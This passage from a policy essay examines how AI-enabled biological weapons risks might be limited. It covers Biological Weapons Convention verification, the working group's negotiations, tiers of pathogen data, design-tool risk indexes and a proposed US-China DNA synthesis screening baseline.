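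That December, American diplomats went further and proposed ending the negotiating process. Brugger reported in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that the treaty's review conference broke off on its last day. Many people blamed Washington, but the Center for Nonproliferation Studies argued that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway because some governments were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the treaty. Mahley complained that one delegation wanted export controls dissolved once the protocol took effect.

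Mahley's point about numbers has become stronger since 2001. Zakaria and Naik warn that a weapon could now come from a network of small laboratories that have AI design tools and benchtop DNA synthesisers and that inspectors of high-security sites would never visit. But they question his standard. They accept that nobody can verify all biological research, and propose using several sources of information to judge compliance on a scale rather than as a yes or no. A scale would be much more useful for a poor country that wants to comply but lacks the staff than against a government that lies.

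For now, members rely on voluntary annual declarations called confidence-building measures. Smith and colleagues found that only 60 of 189 states parties had filed one every year since 2020, and that 35 had never filed one by mid-2025. The forms cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, laws and vaccine plants, but not AI models, so a government could answer every question honestly without mentioning the systems that an AI limit would apply to.

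### A scientific body or an added understanding

The proposal nearest to adoption is a scientific advisory mechanism, which would advise members on what new technology makes possible. Scientists tested the idea in 2024 in an exercise on AI. The planned mechanism would have a group open to any member state and a smaller committee that writes the reports, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. In August 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed that the larger group would report to member states every year.

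The speakers at UNIDIR's August meeting wanted the mechanism to remain strictly advisory, so it could not restrict a model or accuse a government. James Lewis of CEPA doubted that anyone understood AI well enough to set technical thresholds for a limit. As an international panel, the mechanism could remove that obstacle by assessing what biological models can do and giving negotiators a common starting point. But annual reports may be too slow when companies release new models every few months.

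Member states could also agree on an additional understanding of the existing text. They have often done this at review conferences. In 1996 they confirmed that the treaty forbids the use of biological weapons, although Article I doesn't mention use. They could declare that the treaty covers agents designed with AI, or pledge not to use AI to develop biological weapons. These statements wouldn't need ratification, but they would add little to Article I. An understanding about Article IV would be more valuable. If states agreed that "necessary measures" include safeguards on AI models with dangerous biological capabilities, each government would have a specific duty that others could ask about. But every member state would have to accept the wording, including those that see such safeguards as a way to deny them technology.

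### Trump's verification offer

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" and said the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC. This was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. American diplomats then encouraged other countries at the General Assembly's disarmament committee to join the initiative.

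Fluegel (2025) gave the optimistic reading of the speech in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 4 December. He thought the speech mattered as a political signal, because a reluctant United States had shown interest and Russia had called the idea "brilliant", but he did not think AI could solve the verification problem. He suggested that diplomats could keep Trump's attention by offering him a way to export American AI. Poorer countries would get tools for medical research and for writing their declarations, and the United States would meet some of its obligations under Article X. Fluegel also warned that Washington had not followed up and that the opportunity was already slipping away.

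The arms control blog The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* is much more sceptical. Its author waited for the treaty meetings of December 2025 before judging the offer, and found that the United States had submitted no working paper and had instead held a lunchtime event on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested there that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it with AI. When a participant from a non-governmental organisation asked how AI could be prepared for verification and kept trustworthy, the speakers avoided the question.

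Events since then have mostly supported the sceptic. In March 2026, Smith and colleagues wrote that the treaty's members had held only exploratory discussions of AI-enabled verification. Fluegel's practical suggestion is still worth trying, because a government can accept help with its paperwork without agreeing to anything on verification.

### What AI analysis could detect

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a modest system in which software would compare declarations in many languages with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchasing records. It might flag a laboratory that had suddenly bought equipment for handling very infectious organisms, or a busy institute that had stopped publishing. A human analyst would review each alert, and a government could then decide whether to ask a question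 under Article V. The article proposes testing this in a voluntary one-year pilot.

The result would be a lead that would be difficult to turn into proof. An institute may stop publishing because it has started secret weapons work, or because it has lost a grant. Smith and colleagues note that the data are incomplete and easy to misread, and that peaceful and prohibited research often look the same. False alarms could also far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a system watched 10,000 facilities, one of which was making weapons, and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones. It would produce about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one.

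Gaps in the data would also skew the results. Of the 113 states that submitted declarations in the period covered by the UN support unit's 2025 report, 74 kept them restricted, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. A system that used only public information would scrutinise open countries most closely and secretive ones least. A government could also feed it false records. China and the United States are each unlikely to accept a finding from a system run by the other, and the BWC has no institution that could hear the dispute. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) concludes that AI can assist analysts but can't replace human judgement about compliance.

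Better evidence would have to come from inside the facilities. Researchers in Hamburg are developing an AI model that monitors industrial production and detects when bacteria no longer match their expected profile, which might mean that someone has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. They are trying to do this without exposing the manufacturer's secrets, which would address one of Mahley's objections. The model would work only at sites where a government had agreed to install it, which would not include a secret weapons plant.

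### The working group's last week

The BWC's members agreed in 2022 to set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including its verification. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block the result. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reported in February that negotiators had agreed on 75% of the text, at least provisionally. By the end of August the figure was 93.5%, according to the UN support unit's count, reported in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

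That percentage makes the group look closer to success than it is. All agreement is provisional until members accept the whole report, and they left the hardest questions until last. In August the chair set aside the role of consensus in any new bodies, the powers of the annual states' meeting, and trade sanctions. Even full agreement on verification would only create another working group to discuss possible measures.

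Iran and Russia raised the objections in recent sessions, and a week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC. But the US delegation also questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, less than a year after Trump had promised to enforce the treaty. It also proposed deleting the sentence on the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that Tianjin University developed with Johns Hopkins University and an international network of academies. China had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and refused anything weaker. If the United States and China cannot agree to acknowledge a voluntary code that scientists from both countries helped write, they will struggle to agree on AI limits in the same forum.

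The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on the 11th. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to reach consensus that week. The main recommendations under discussion were the scientific mechanism, a second mechanism for international cooperation, and a path towards verification. None of these would limit an AI model. The annual meeting of states, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, will set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which could adopt the recommendations.

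Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie reported for CBW Events that some delegates have already wondered privately about moving the work to a different forum, and he called the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. That treaty bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would be a poor basis for limits on AI, which have to apply long before anyone has a weapon.

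## Which limits could be agreed and how compliance could be checked

Governments could limit what general AI models will do, who can use biological design tools, who can obtain the most dangerous pathogen data, or what the makers of DNA and RNA will produce. Different people control each of these, and foreign governments can see some much better than others.

The limit could also be very narrow. *AIxBio*, a policy page from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, names two harms that governments should address at a minimum. In the first, AI makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories. In the second, AI substantially helps someone create new variants of a pathogen or an entirely new biological construct. Both definitions cover only agents that could start a pandemic among people or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants.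 A limit based on them would leave most biology unrestricted, but it would also not cover anthrax or the toxin designs that Anthropic reported in September.

### General AI models

Developers would have to test each model for these harms before release and block the relevant help for anyone they had not vetted. Governments would have to decide which tests meet the requirement. The leading American companies already do some of this voluntarily. In August, Owens reported that Anthropic's Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing a drug. Owens also reported that the company did not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model.

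A foreign government could remotely check some of a developer's safeguards by questioning its public chatbot and recording which requests it refuses. The government could not see what the developer's staff, approved customers or armed forces can use. Safeguards on an open-weight model offer less reassurance, because people who download the model can remove them. According to an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of dual-use biology but have much less effective safeguards. Chinese developers would therefore have to do more to comply with the same rule, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse it.

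### Biological design tools

Design tools are harder to limit because so many people make them. *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built an index to find out which ones need attention. They defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They selected 57 of the most advanced and mapped where each came from and how it might contribute to misuse. They then scored each tool on its potentially harmful capabilities and on how mature and available it was, and combined the scores.

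RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. At least eight of the Red tools (more than 60%) were open source. The researchers chose the 57 because they were advanced, so the 23% rated Red is not an estimate for all 1,131 tools.

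These numbers support restricting only a few tools. NTI proposed a way to do this in January 2026. As Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe it, the scheme has four risk levels, and the checks on a user, institution and project depend on the tool's level and on whether the user queries it on somebody else's server or downloads it. A host can watch for suspicious patterns of queries and cut a user off, which is impossible after a download. Many developers lack the means to host their tools, so Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the US government to provide a hosting service.

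Scientists may resist limits on access to models. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, only through a server. After scientists objected, it released the code and offered the model's parameters to eligible noncommercial researchers on request.

Another state could easily see whether a developer had published a tool, but not who was using a private one. Developers in 24 countries made the 57 tools in RAND's index, so an agreement between the United States and China would leave out some of those developers. RAND plans to turn the index into a continuously updated observatory, with public summaries and more detail for trusted governments. That could give officials a common list to discuss if China accepted RAND's scores and RAND treated China as a trusted government.

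### Why thresholds are hard to set

A compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. It suits the largest chatbots, which need huge data centres that few companies can afford, but not biological models, many of which, as Zakaria notes, developers can build with modest computing power and open data.

Even a large biological model can fall below a threshold meant for chatbots. Evo 2, which models DNA, has 40 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence. A common approximation gives the computing involved:

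training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of data ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which is over four times as many as Evo 2's training used. A threshold low enough to cover Evo 2 would also cover many ordinary language models, but it would exclude smaller design tools. It would also treat a model of crop genes the same as a model of human viruses.

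The obvious alternative, measuring what a model can do, would require durable performance thresholds, which James Lewis of CEPA says do not yet exist. He draws a comparison with missile controls. A missile's range and payload are physical quantities that engineers can estimate, and they stay much the same until somebody rebuilds the missile. A model's score depends on the test and may rise when a user connects the model to other software. The Frontier Model Forum is particularly concerned about AI agents using design tools. A tool might stay within a limit when tested alone but exceed it when an agent runs it.

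Lewis's objection is strong against a number written into a treaty, which governments would struggle to revise, but weaker against domestic rules, because a regulator can change its tests every few months. Two governments could agree on the harms they want to prevent and let their own regulators choose the tests, though each would have to trust the tests the other's regulator chose.

### Pathogen data

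Governments could control the data used to train AI models instead of judging the finished models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026), a proposal that Johns Hopkins researchers helped lead, argues that computing power and code are now widely accessible, while good biological data still takes money and expertise to produce. The proposal would sort this data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

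| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Users prove who they are |
| 3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect people spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
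| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would bring their own code to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they could analyse the data but not take it away. Staff would check any results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use such a system for patient records, but nobody has shown that it works for training large AI models.

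The rules would cover only newly created data, and would stop applying to any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of Evo 2 and of ESM3, a protein model, left out certain virus data, and both models did worse on related tasks. But when some of the researchers behind the proposal trained Evo 2 further on data of the excluded kind, its performance improved. Excluding data therefore protects an open-weight model only while the data is hard to get, and much of the existing data is public. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says that developers have to guess which data to leave out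 because they have no expert guidance.

Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in assuming that the most dangerous capabilities depend on measurements of what a virus does, as well as on its genetic sequence. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its sequence alone. If that approach works more generally, the levels will need redrawing.

A foreign government could see that a public database had started to check its users, but it could not see the data a military laboratory keeps private. Data also crosses borders instantly, so Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something similar.

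### DNA and RNA synthesis

The last point at which limits could apply is when someone orders synthetic DNA after using the AI. In synthesis screening, suppliers compare orders with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and can delay or refuse suspicious orders. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that cannot audit or punish non-members.

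Screening of DNA orders has gaps. Lists of known threats may miss unfamiliar designs, each supplier normally sees only its own orders, and some laboratories own machines that make DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want suppliers to judge a sequence by what it does instead of by whether it matches a list, and want similar checks built into the machines. The software for judging function is still in development.

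Neither the United States nor China requires every DNA supplier to screen orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a workable new US system for federally funded science and calls on Congress to extend screening requirements to everyone else. A Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar would make screening of orders and customers compulsory and create a federal list of sequences of concern. Neither a committee nor the full Senate had voted on it by August 2026. A narrower House bill, introduced that month, keeps both provisions but omits the Senate bill's testing programme for new safeguards and its wider review of federal biosecurity rules.

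Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on nucleic acid synthesis screening. Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American screening rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

### The cost to medicine

Limits at any of these points could hinder legitimate research. Lewis recalls that people working on earlier biological controls even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also be used to make weapons. AI tools also have both legitimate and harmful uses, and much of the burden of restricting them would fall on vaccine and drug researchers.

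Supporters of limits reply that the scope can be narrow. A narrow limit would leave most of medicine unaffected, since a cancer researcher would rarely need data above level 0, but the burden would fall mainly on scientists preparing for the next outbreak. Some of RAND's Red tools, for example, predict which mutations might help a virus evade immunity, which vaccine designers also want to know.

Those scientists could get access as vetted users. The US National Institutes of Health already vets researchers who want sensitive human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that its committees can take months and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary. They propose guaranteed deadlines, independent appeals and public money for a secure platform that small laboratories could use. These measures would help scientists in the United States, but an American board might still reject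 a Chinese virologist. Vetting also does little about the state-linked scientists in Anthropic's report, some of whom might have passed an ordinary check of their identity and employer.

Control at the physical step, where DNA orders are screened, hinders research the least. ChinaTalk points out that ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years, so a short check makes little difference. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimated that each £1 spent on screening in Britain would avert £3.50 in losses, although any such figure depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a rare disaster. Screening is the most successful of the three answers to the dual-use objection, but it helps only when an attacker needs a commercial supplier.

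None of these replies deals with open-weight release, which nobody can undo once others have copies. A limit would have to apply before release, when the evidence of danger is weakest and the developer can honestly point to the medical benefits. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest requiring a documented risk assessment at that stage, which would at least make someone responsible for the decision.

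### A US-China baseline for screening

ChinaTalk proposes that the United States and China start with synthesis screening. The two governments would agree on a baseline for which DNA and RNA orders suppliers must screen, which categories of pathogen or toxin sequence require a closer look, and what suppliers must find out about customers. Each government would impose the baseline on its own suppliers. Each would report once a year how much of its market the screening covered, how many orders suppliers had screened, and how many they had passed to a human reviewer. Each would handle suspicious customers privately and would not have to name them.

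Much of the groundwork for screening already exists. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss-based organisation that grew out of NTI's work, offers suppliers a basic screening tool called the Common Mechanism and has worked with Chinese companies and experts. Two large suppliers with Chinese links, BGI and GenScript, belong to the industry consortium. China's Biosecurity Law requires officials to monitor materials that could be used for bioterrorism, which ChinaTalk interprets as a possible legal basis for screening.

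The governments would have to choose what to count, such as companies or capacity. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and firms with roughly 80% of world capacity already screen. Because the first figure counts companies and the second measures capacity, they can't be combined to show how much of China's output goes unscreened.

Suppose a country has 100 suppliers, and the five largest fill 80% of its orders. If only those five screen, the country can report coverage of either 5% of suppliers or 80% of orders. If 45 small firms that together fill another 5% of orders also start screening, coverage rises to 50% of suppliers but only 85% of orders.

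The share of orders screened better measures how much DNA is checked. But it depends on commercial data that companies don't like to disclose, and a foreign government would find it hard to confirm. The share of suppliers that have passed an outside audit is easier to confirm, and it draws attention to the small firms an attacker might seek out. The two governments should report both. Neither measure shows whether the checks work, so a neutral body such as IBBIS could also send suppliers harmless test orders and publish the overall results.

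### Acting in parallel

Each country could adopt this baseline through parallel action, putting safeguards in place for its own reasons and showing that it has done so, without relying on the other's promise. ChinaTalk calls this "demonstrated" cooperation, as opposed to "contingent" cooperation, in which a side that keeps its word loses out if the other cheats, as when a country gives up its missiles and its rival secretly keeps them. Screening DNA orders makes a country safer even if its rival doesn't screen them.

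The United States can decide to screen DNA orders regardless of what China does, but the value of that screening depends partly on China, because a customer refused in one country can try a supplier in the other. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would restrict imports from foreign suppliers that don't meet American standards. That would protect the United States from some orders placed abroad, but not from an attacker who ordered DNA and used it outside the country.

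ChinaTalk advises against taking the baseline to the Biological Weapons Convention, because the old disputes there over inspection and cheating could carry over to it. The record of the treaty's working group supports this advice. So does Lewis's preference for small groups, although he would rather amend existing non-proliferation agreements than write new ones for AI.

But bilateral talks have drawbacks too. A US-China agreement would not cover every supplier, since two-thirds are outside China by ChinaTalk's count and not all of those are American. A tariff dispute could also halt the talks. The best course is probably for the two countries to agree on the baseline and publish it, so that others can adopt it without joining a negotiation. BWC members could later recognise screening as one of the "necessary measures" that Article IV requires. By then they would have some evidence of how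 well it worked.

### Whether screening limits AI

Screening appeals to both governments partly because it places no requirements on AI developers. ChinaTalk presents this as an advantage, since neither side has to weaken its models or slow its laboratories. But it also means the baseline would limit only what people can do with a design after an AI system has helped them produce it. An American or Chinese laboratory could still publish the weights of a Red-rated design tool without violating the agreement.
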